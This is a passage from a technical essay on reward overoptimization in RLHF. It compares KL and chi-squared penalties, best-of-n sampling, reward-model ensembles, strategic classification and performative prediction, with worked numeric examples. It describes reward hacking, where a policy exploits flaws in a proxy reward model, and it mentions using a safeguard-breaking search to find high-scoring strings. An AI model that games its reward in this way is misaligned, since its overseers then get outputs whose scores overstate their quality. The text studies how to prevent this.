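Kwa and colleagues caution that these are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the training process determines whether a real policy belongs to it. They consider the failure likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because making the errors more extreme can then raise the reward more than keeping the answers good. They also note that a model with a limited context window has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem is a guide to what happens when rewards look heavy-tailed over a large enough range.

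Selection can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer accepts only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a cutoff, and keeps raising the cutoff. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of accepted responses returns to the reference policy's average. How well the pass/fail evaluator discussed earlier works at a high cutoff therefore also depends on the error's tail.

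### Why light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best response's true reward grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The factor exp(r̂/λ) splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. Because the two are independent, the true reward has the same distribution as if the policy had optimized it directly. The error adds to the KL divergence but does not lower the true reward, as long as both tails are light enough for the best response to exist.

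If the error isn't independent of the true reward, it can stop the true reward from improving even when it is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The reward model is exact except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. As the cutoff rises, the average true reward of accepted responses approaches 1, because nearly all of them come from the noisy range, and those near the top of that range need less noise to pass. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give the limit as 0.

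In the one-feature example, the dependence is stronger because φ determines both the true reward and the error. The error is light-tailed by this definition, but the true reward falls without limit.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores for random strings and the Starling scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

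Sampling rarely finds extreme responses, so another experiment used a method designed to break language models' safeguards to search for high-scoring strings. The best one scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that gave this string 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 points for 13.4 nats of divergence, which is far worse than ordinary selection.

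These results suggest that the two reward models are light-tailed, but 16,000 samples reveal only the rewards that best-of-16,000 could reach, at a divergence of about 8.7 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings. The experiments also measured the proxy reward, not its error. Kwa and colleagues point out that the error could be heavy-tailed even if the proxy is light-tailed, although they consider this unlikely. The true reward would need a heavy tail that cancels the error's.

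If reward models are light-tailed, the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the true reward. They acknowledge other possibilities, including that OpenAI's reward models have heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

A developer can make the proxy reward light-tailed by capping it. The error can still be large, however, because an answer with an ordinary score can be catastrophically bad. Capping can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with capped rewards, which has no reason to consider the size of very large gains and losses.

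### A penalty based on squared ratios

The chi-squared divergence, χ², grows faster than KL when a policy favors rare responses. Let w be the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability. Then χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. The change in expected error is the average of (w − 1) times the error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

rise in expected error ≤ σ√χ²

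where σ is now just the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy. The bound needs this standard deviation to be finite but makes no other assumption about the tail.

Suppose the training objective is the proxy reward minus (κ/2)χ², where κ is the penalty weight. A policy that does at least as well as the reference on this objective can lose at most σ²/(2κ), the same bound as for KL in the sub-Gaussian case. The factor of one half also makes the two penalties nearly equal for policies close to the reference.

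Under the χ² penalty, w increases linearly with the proxy reward above a cutoff and is zero below it, whereas under the KL penalty it increases exponentially. In the one-feature example, the difference is large when the weight is small.

| Penalty weight | True gain with KL | True gain with χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | −1,150 | 1.9 |
| 0.0001 | −12.5 million | 2.1 |

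The χ² penalty is more conservative at first and does worse than KL at a weight of 0.25, but the developer can then reduce its weight a thousandfold without doing any harm. The true gain eventually falls below zero, at a weight of around 10⁻¹⁶.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to modify DPO. Its method, χPO, replaces DPO's logarithm of w with w + ln w, which amounts to penalizing both divergences. The paper bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of any policy that the reference covers well, meaning one that does not rely on responses the reference rarely gives. One part of the bound grows with the penalty weight, because a heavy penalty limits the use of good information, and another grows as the weight falls, because errors then affect the policy more.

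In a small example, no KL weight works well. The numbers here are for a version with 100 comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, two rare answers 0.5% of the time each, and a worthless answer otherwise. The true reward is 0.5 for the safe answer, 1 for one rare answer, and 0 for the other. In about 13% of datasets, neither rare answer appears, so the reward model may credit the wrong one. If it does, the best response with λ = 0.1 gives that answer 60% of the time and has a true reward of 0.20, less than the reference policy's 0.255. The best KL weight achieves 0.42. A χ² penalty achieves 0.48 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.49 at its best weight.

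The guarantee assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences, and its constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that no guarantee of this kind is possible for general preferences, which may contain cycles.

### Correlation with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers proxy rewards that correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. It defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. The one-feature policy starts overoptimizing at 8 nats but, by this definition, starts reward hacking only at 32 nats.

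Let ρ be the correlation, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The χ² limit applies to the remainder, which gives their main theorem:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ

The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², so with a correlation of 0.5, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the policy reaches at least 87% of that maximum.

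In the one-feature example, ρ² is 0.97. At a KL of half a nat, the theorem guarantees a true gain of 0.80, close to the actual 0.875. But χ² is exp(2KL) − 1 here, so the theorem stops guaranteeing any gain at about 2.5 nats, long before the true gain peaks.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in RLHF and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a small grid world. They ran each setting five times and report results with each method's best penalty weight. In RLHF, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The median true reward was 16.37 for the base policy and fell to 9.16 without a penalty. Both KL and χ² prevented this loss, with medians of 16.81 and 16.94. The difference between them is too small to establish that one is better, since the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27.

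In the insulin simulation, the choice of which distribution to penalize mattered more than the choice of divergence. Penalizing changes in the policy's choice of dose did not improve on the base policy, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in the states and doses that the policy reached over time improved the true reward by about a third with either divergence. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot giving a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

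### Does χ² work better in practice?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared χPO with DPO by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged how often the model's summaries beat a baseline.

| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
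| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, the methods perform about equally well, but a poor setting does much less damage with χPO, as in the one-feature example. The comparison somewhat favors χPO, because at the same weight it applies a χ² penalty in addition to the KL penalty. χPO also doesn't eliminate overoptimization. At a weight of 0.05, its win rate fell by about 8 percentage points between the second and fourth passes.

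Best-of-n allows a cleaner test because it involves no training. From the earlier probability ratios, its χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). For n = 1,000, the expected error is at most 22σ for any error with finite variance, compared with 3.4σ for sub-Gaussian error. At a fixed n, the expected error therefore stays bounded even under heavy tails, although the bound grows roughly with √n.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that some problems have losses that grow this way. It measures the reward model's accuracy by ε, the square root of the model's average squared error under the reference policy. In the worst case, best-of-n leaves a shortfall of about ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of n, while the best possible method leaves one proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.001 would mean shortfalls of 0.01 and 0.001.

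Their alternative draws n responses to estimate the cutoff for the χ² best response, then accepts responses with probabilities proportional to w. Its worst-case guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows, though its actual performance can fall to the guaranteed level. It needs far fewer draws than sampling from the KL best response. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.05, the number of draws scales with 20 under χ² and with e²⁰, about 500 million, under KL.

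Huang, Block and colleagues compared the χ² sampler with best-of-8,192 on math and science questions. With a small reward model, best-of-n reduced Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on grade-school math by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the χ² sampler roughly preserved it. With the largest reward model and Mistral-7B, best-of-n raised accuracy on the same questions by 64%, compared with 53% for the χ² sampler. Caution helps when the reward model is unreliable but can limit the gains when it is good. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that right-or-wrong grading creates the conditions in which their theory predicts best-of-n will do well.

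### Choosing the amount of optimization from labels

A developer who can measure the true reward on a sample of responses can look directly for its peak, using a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues called HedgeTune. HedgeTune converts each proxy score to a percentile and uses the sample to estimate the true reward at each percentile. Best-of-n gives each percentile a known weight, so the same sample is enough to predict the average true reward for every n. HedgeTune then finds the n at which this average stops rising.

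The procedure can also tune the temperature of soft best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring response but not always the highest. Khalaf and colleagues add a third option, best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. When the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the exponential tilt at the same average proxy reward. A developer can therefore closely approximate a KL best response without training.

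In their experiment with a proxy reversed only among its top 5% of scores, tuning the temperature raised the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on labels from a gold reward model, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs. Tuning found a setting near the peak when the true reward rose and then fell, but the best choice was the reference policy when the proxy was harmful throughout.

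HedgeTune gives no bound on the error or the loss, and it assumes the curve has a single peak, which is not always true. It also needs labels for the responses that best-of-n would choose, most of which are in the top 1/n of scores. In the one-feature example, a developer who labeled 1,000 responses would probably see none beyond the turning point.

### Which assumptions can a designer check?

The guarantees limit different things and require different information.

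| Method and assumption | What is bounded | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, sub-Gaussian error | Error at a fixed divergence; loss against the reference at a fixed λ | How common extreme errors are |
| KL penalty, exponential tail | Error at a fixed divergence; loss against the reference only if λ is high enough | How fast the tail falls |
| KL penalty, heavy tail | Neither | None that would help |
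| χ² penalty, finite variance | Error at a fixed χ²; loss against the reference at a fixed κ | Standard deviation of the error |
| Correlated proxy | Loss against the reference, if the proxy gain is large enough | Correlation and χ² |
| χ² sampling | Shortfall against well-covered policies, for any sufficiently large n | Average squared error and coverage |
| HedgeTune | Nothing; it estimates the best setting | True rewards among the highest-scoring responses |

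Some of this information is easy to get. Training logs show the KL divergence and whether the proxy gain is at least λ × KL. Human ratings of a few hundred reference responses give rough estimates of the error's standard deviation and its correlation with the true reward, unless rare errors dominate both. But no realistic number of ratings can show how large the error is on responses the reference policy gives one time in a million, and the KL guarantees depend on those errors.

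The χ² guarantees avoid this problem but weaken quickly as the policy moves away from the reference. χ² is always at least exp(KL) − 1, so a policy 20 nats from the reference has a √χ² of at least 22,000. The bound then allows even an error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to average 220 points under the policy. χ² is also difficult to estimate from samples, because a few responses with huge probability ratios can account for most of it. A developer who wants a useful χ² guarantee therefore has to keep the policy within a few nats of the reference.

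## Evaluators that anticipate gaming, and reward-model ensembles

A penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference. A developer can also change the reward model so that optimizing for a high score does less harm. Research on strategic classification focuses on changing the evaluator, because Jury usually can't control how hard it is for people to change their features.

### Raising the cutoff

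Hardt and colleagues give Jury an algorithm for separable costs, such as the price of books. Jury starts with a sample of people whose true labels it knows.

1. Compute the cost of each person's original features.
2. Find the cutoff on this cost that would misclassify the fewest people in the sample if nobody responded.
3. Publish a cutoff that is higher by just under 2, the most that anyone will pay for acceptance.

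In the book example, this gives the cutoff of 149. Hardt and colleagues' proof that the rule is nearly optimal holds for any pattern of true labels, including patterns no efficient algorithm could learn. People whose features have the same cost can change to any other given features at the same cost as each other, so every rule ends up treating them alike, and Jury only has to learn a single cutoff. Their formula gives a worst-case figure of about 400,000 examples to come within 10 percentage points of the best accuracy with 95% confidence.

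If changing each feature has a fixed cost per unit, the total cost is a weighted sum of the features, with the unit costs as weights. Jury uses that sum as its score, so each feature counts in proportion to its unit cost. How well the features predict the label affects only where the cutoff goes. A feature that people can change at no cost gets no weight, however informative it was before anyone responded. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a social network that ranks pages. The number of likes may be informative but is easy to inflate, so a network operator who anticipates gaming gives it little weight.

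Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They gave each of 15 features a weight for how much a spammer would lose by changing it. Removing links or phone numbers defeats the purpose of much spam, so they set that weight at 1 per standard deviation. A spammer loses little by adding words or capital letters, so they set that weight at 0.1.

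Their classifier was more accurate than a support vector machine, a standard method that ignores gaming, even when there was little gaming and the assumed cost model was partly wrong. Mixing in the support vector machine's weights often worked even better. However, Hardt and colleagues did not observe real spammers responding to the classifier. They calculated the responses from a cost model related to the one they had used to build it.

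For general costs, "Strategic Classification" proves that finding the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard, even if Jury knows everyone's true label and the costs behave like distances. In the proof, moving between two points costs either 1.5 or 2.5, and only the lower cost is less than the benefit of being accepted. Accepting one point therefore also lets in everyone who can reach it at a cost of 1.5, and choosing which points to accept becomes as hard as solving a general logic puzzle. The theorem rules out only approximations whose error shrinks as the population grows, so a rule within one percentage point of the best could still be easy to find.

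This hardness has little bearing on RLHF, where the developer's problem is that they don't know the true reward. A developer who knew the true reward of every response could use it as the reward model, and the policy's best response to a given reward model has an exact formula.

### Discounting a feature

In the one-feature example, the fitted slope of 1 gives a true gain of −2.5 at λ = 0.1. Cutting the slope to 0.4 moves the mean of φ from 10 to 4 and restores the true gain of 2. Raising λ to 0.25 instead has the same effect, so with only one feature, any result of discounting the slope can also be reached by changing the KL weight.

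Suppose that responses have a second feature ψ, such as organization. It is independent of φ, also follows a standard normal distribution, and adds 0.5ψ − 0.025ψ² to the true reward. Raising ψ helps half as much as raising φ at first, but it continues to increase the true reward until ψ = 10. A straight-line fit gives ψ a slope of 0.5.

| Slope for φ | Slope for ψ | λ | Mean of φ | Mean of ψ | True gain |
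|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | −0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 3.875 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 4.5 |

The second row uses the best KL weight for the original slopes, but its true gain is still lower than from discounting φ alone, because a single weight restrains both features equally. The discounted policy moves further from the reference, 20.5 nats compared with 14.2, but its true gain would still be 3.59 if the developer stopped it at 14.2. The last row gives the best result possible with any pair of slopes at λ = 0.1. That pair doubles the slope for ψ, so a leader who anticipates the response may also have to overweight some features.

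In strategic classification, Jury discounts features that are cheap to change, and it can find out what a book costs. Here, the KL penalty is the same for shifting φ or ψ by one standard deviation. The developer instead discounts φ because it stops predicting quality sooner, which is hard to see in reference responses. A developer who already knows that long answers turn into padding can apply this discount by subtracting a length penalty. Finding features that nobody has thought of requires another signal, and disagreement between reward models is one candidate.

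### Combining several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores of an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models, into one reward:

- The mean reward is the average score.
- The worst-case reward is the lowest score.
- The uncertainty-weighted reward is the average score minus w times the variance of the scores, where w is a weight that the developer chooses.

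If four models score a response at 2 and a fifth scores it at −3, the mean reward is 1 and the worst-case reward is −3. The variance is 4, so with w = 0.5 the uncertainty-weighted reward is −1.

The lowest score is meaningful only if the models use a common scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that Bradley-Terry training lets each model add any constant to all its scores for a given prompt. A model that scored every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others would always set the minimum, so the other models would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small training penalty that pulls the scores for each pair of responses toward a sum of zero.

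In the one-feature example, suppose two reward models have slopes of 0.75 and 1.25. The mean reward is φ, as before. For positive φ, the worst-case reward is 0.75φ. The variance is 0.0625φ², so with w = 2 the uncertainty-weighted reward is φ − 0.125φ², which equals the true reward.

| Reward | True gain at λ = 0.1 | True gain at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.5 | −1,150 |
| Worst-case | 0.5 | −628 |
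| Uncertainty-weighted, w = 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The worst-case reward is only a discount here, so it fails once λ is small enough. The uncertainty-weighted reward has a turning point because the gap between the models' scores widens as φ grows, but I chose the slopes and w to make this reward match the true one. If both models had a slope of 1, their scores would always be equal, and all three rewards would be the same.

 

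### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. Each ensemble consisted of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree.

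Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final gold reward under best-of-n sampling by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when the labels were noisy. Optimizing the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted reward did not lead to overoptimization, even at n = 12,500, but optimizing the mean reward did when the labels were noisy.

With reinforcement learning, these two conservative rewards reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. With noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but grew by only about 20% when it optimized the uncertainty-weighted reward. Optimizing the mean evidently led the policy toward responses that some of the models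 scored too highly.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

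The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time, on both the Reddit and assistant tasks. Models that shared their pretraining tended to score the same responses too highly.

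Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining therefore worked better. With best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the summaries they selected beat the reference policy's 90% of the time when scored by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. With reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores still fell in some runs with the more diverse ensembles, but only when the ensembles used the smallest reward models.

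The members of each ensemble in Coste and colleagues' study differed only in fine-tuning. The two studies also disagree about conservative rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually performed best or close to it, and that the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Conservative rewards did slightly better only for smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Coste and colleagues obtained their main results with much smaller reward models. However, they still saw gains at 1.3 billion parameters.

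Eisenstein and colleagues also found failures that no ensemble prevented. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After the policy was trained against an ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and news summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

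### Later versions

Training several reward models takes a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (December 2025) reviews methods that need less: ensembles whose members share one model and differ only in their output layers or in small trainable add-ons, and methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one. Sharing a pretrained model gives up the diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

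Other work builds the same caution into policy training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates reward uncertainty from ensembles or from prompted language models and includes it in the training objective. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the worst-case reward to DPO. It subtracts an average for each prompt to make the implicit rewards of several policies comparable, then takes the lowest.

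Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of Coste and colleagues' rewards from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can make low scores more likely than the ensemble suggests, but pays λ for each nat of divergence from the ensemble's distribution of scores. The adversary's best choice gives the response a reward of

−λ ln(average of exp(−score/λ))

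This is the exponential tilt again, now toward low scores. The formula gives the mean score when λ is very large, because the adversary can then change little, and the lowest score as λ approaches zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it gives the uncertainty-weighted reward with w = 1/(2λ). Hahami and colleagues also apply Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of RLHF to an uncertain reward, which flips the signs in the formula, so uncertainty raises a response's reward.

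They recommend the normal version as a default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate much about a distribution beyond its mean and variance. λ must be large for that version to work well on the response with four scores of 2 and one of −3.

| λ | Exact formula | Uncertainty-weighted, w = 1/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −19 |

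Hahami and colleagues note that the normal version can fall below every score in the ensemble, as it does in the last row. Coste and colleagues used values of w such as 0.1 and 0.5, but at the KL weight of 0.01 that worked for them, the default would set w to 50. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary's penalty weight need not equal the KL weight, and they report no experiments showing how to set the penalty weight.

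### Errors that the models share

Suppose that each of K reward models has an error with variance τ², and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of all K² variances and covariances, divided by K². There are K variances of τ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρτ², so

variance of the average error = τ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.5, five models leave 60% of the variance, and adding more never reduces it below 50%.

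In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) derive the same formula and express it as an effective number of independent models, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), which can't exceed 1/ρ. In one of their tests, four real reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

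The error bound from the previous section, σ√(2KL), gives a sense of the benefit. For the same bound, the divergence can grow in proportion to the effective number of models, so four models with an effective number of 1.5 would allow 12 nats instead of 8.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) finds the same limit for the accuracy of a combined panel. In its formula, ten independent models that are each right 84% of the time reach 99.9% accuracy together. If the models have a correlation of 0.5 between them, adding more never raises the panel's accuracy above 92%.

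Conservative rewards can't remove a shared error either. If every model overrates a response by one point, the mean and the minimum both rise by a point, and so does the uncertainty-weighted reward, because the variance stays the same. Afrin and Shihab prove that nothing computed from the scores alone can reveal such an error, because the scores would be identical if the response really were a point better.

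Disagreement between reward models can still be a useful warning if they disagree most on unfamiliar responses, where their shared errors also tend to be large. That would explain why conservative rewards helped in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The warning fails for the lists and long summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found, which suggests that optimization can push a policy so far from the training data that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

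Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to grade-school math problems. The answer with the highest mean score was correct for 10% of the 120 test problems. The other methods ranged from 7.5% to 10.8%, and none was reliably better or worse. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have solved about 37%. Using all five models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average and reduced how much the chosen answer's score overstated its quality. The policy that generated the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the comparison may not carry over to stronger policies.

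Detecting errors that all the reward models share takes outside information, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer. If this outside standard is imperfect, its own errors look exactly like shared ones. Afrin and Shihab show that two standards with independent errors can solve this problem, but their guarantee was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000.

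The correlation may also be rising. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that higher accuracy produces by chance. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The paper measures language models on test questions, so its results apply most directly to developers who use language models as judges.

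### Drawing the evaluator at random

An unpredictable evaluator might be harder for a policy to exploit. Randomness helps in some classification problems. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which half the applicants are qualified and have a feature value of 2, and the rest are unqualified and have a value of 1. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising the feature from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. Every fixed rule is right only half the time, because if Jury accepts only applicants with a 2, all the unqualified applicants raise their value to 2.

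Suppose instead that Jury accepts everyone with a 2 and a random half of those with a 1. Moving up now raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by only 0.5, which is no more than the cost of moving, so nobody moves. Jury is then right 75% of the time.

Braverman and Garg prove a general version for a single feature. When Jury maximizes its accuracy minus the costs to qualified people, some optimal rule gives nobody a reason to move, because the chance of acceptance never rises faster than the cost of moving. Jury has to commit to this rule, because once everyone has stayed put, it could gain accuracy by switching to a sharp cutoff.

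*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the analysis to any number of features. Jury draws a new classifier for each person, and people respond to the average classifier. The best random rule can't be worse than the best fixed one, because Jury can put all the probability on a single classifier.

They also claim that randomizing is strictly better whenever the best fixed rules make some errors and two of them call for different responses. This is not true in general. Suppose that 90% of applicants are qualified, and Jury can require either certificate A or certificate B. Nobody has a certificate yet, and each costs 1.5. Under either fixed rule, everyone buys the required certificate and gets in, so Jury is wrong only about the 10% who are unqualified.

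If Jury picks the rule by a coin toss, one certificate raises an applicant's expected payoff by only 1, and both together cost more than acceptance is worth. Nobody buys either, and Jury wrongly rejects the 90% who are qualified. Uneven odds don't help. If Jury requires A 80% of the time, everyone buys A, but the error rate is 26%. Geary and Gouk's proof assumes that people's best responses always reduce accuracy as much as possible, an assumption that fails when qualified people have to change their features to be accepted.

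In RLHF, drawing a reward model at random from an ensemble for each response has the same effect on the policy as using the ensemble's mean reward. The policy's expected reward is the average of the models' scores, and the KL penalty doesn't depend on the draw, so the exact best response is the same. In the example with slopes of 0.75 and 1.25, the policy responds to a slope of 1, and the true gain at λ = 0.1 is −2.5.

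Drawing one model at the start and keeping it throughout training is worse. The true gain is then 0.5 or −7.0, depending on the draw, and −3.3 on average. Best-of-n also behaves differently if the developer draws a reward model for each prompt. Selection happens after the draw, so the result is a mixture of what each model would have chosen.

Randomness helps Braverman and Garg's Jury because it replaces a jump from rejection to acceptance with a gradual rise, but a scalar reward already rises gradually. Their optimal rule is also designed to keep everyone in place, which in RLHF would mean leaving the reference policy unchanged.

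### The price of caution

Jury's higher cutoff is accurate partly because it makes qualified people bear a cost to be accepted. Milli and colleagues define a classifier's social burden as the minimum cost of gaining acceptance, averaged over qualified people. They prove that if better features always cost more to reach, any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary cutoff after people respond also has a higher social burden.

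Suppose there are 200 homes, each with a different number of books from 0 to 199, and only the children in homes with at least 100 books are qualified.

| Cutoff | Homes that Jury wrongly accepts | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 0 |
| 125 | 24 | 0.13 |
| 149 | 0 | 0.49 |

Milli and colleagues recommend weighing the two drawbacks and often choosing a cutoff between the extremes. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap can widen as the institution becomes more accurate.

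Braverman and Garg count only the costs that qualified people actually incur. Their measure differs from the social burden when some qualified people find acceptance too costly and give up, because those people add to the social burden but incur no cost.

Social burden has no exact counterpart in RLHF, because the KL penalty doesn't burden anyone the way buying books burdens a family. The closest equivalent is the loss to users when a conservative reward marks down good but unusual answers. Suppose an unusual answer has a true reward of 3, and five reward models score it 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. An ordinary answer has a true reward of 2.2, and all five models score it correctly. The reference policy gives the unusual answer 1% of the time and the ordinary one otherwise.

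With λ = 0.1, a policy optimized for the mean reward gives the better answer 97% of the time. With w = 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted reward for that answer is 2, and a policy optimized for this reward gives it about 0.1% of the time. Under the worst-case reward, the policy almost never gives it. The KL penalty already penalizes unusual answers, and a conservative reward penalizes them again if the reward models disagree about them. Penalties such as χ² can also suppress good rare answers.

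Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case reward can reduce performance because it is so conservative, although in their experiments it matched or beat single reward models. An average gold reward can hide the loss from missing good answers, because avoiding bad ones may more than make up for it. A developer could look for this loss by asking people to rate answers with a high mean score and a low minimum. Those ratings would show how often the model that gave the lowest score was right, and would also provide some of the outside information that the ensemble lacks.

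## Retraining the reward model and the order of moves

So far, the developer has trained the reward model once and kept it fixed while the policy changed. In iterated RLHF, the developer retrains it each round with new comparisons of the current policy's responses. In the one-feature example, this provides data from beyond the turning point at φ = 4, which the reference policy almost never reaches. But the policy then adapts to the new reward model too, so the process may never settle, or may settle at a bad outcome.

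### Stable and optimal predictors

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study such loops in general. Deploying a predictor with parameters θ produces data with some distribution D(θ), and they define

performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same predictor.

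They show the difference between the stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of heads. Retraining moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, 74% and 74.8%, and it settles at the stable forecast of 75%, which matches the coin's chance of heads. The optimal forecast is 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

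Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is also much easier to verify than optimality. A developer can check stability with data from one predictor, but checking optimality requires knowing how the data would change under every alternative predictor.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

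- The loss is strongly convex, so it curves upward everywhere by at least some amount γ.
- The loss is smooth, so its slope changes by at most β when the parameters or the data change by one unit.
- The data are ε-sensitive, so changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

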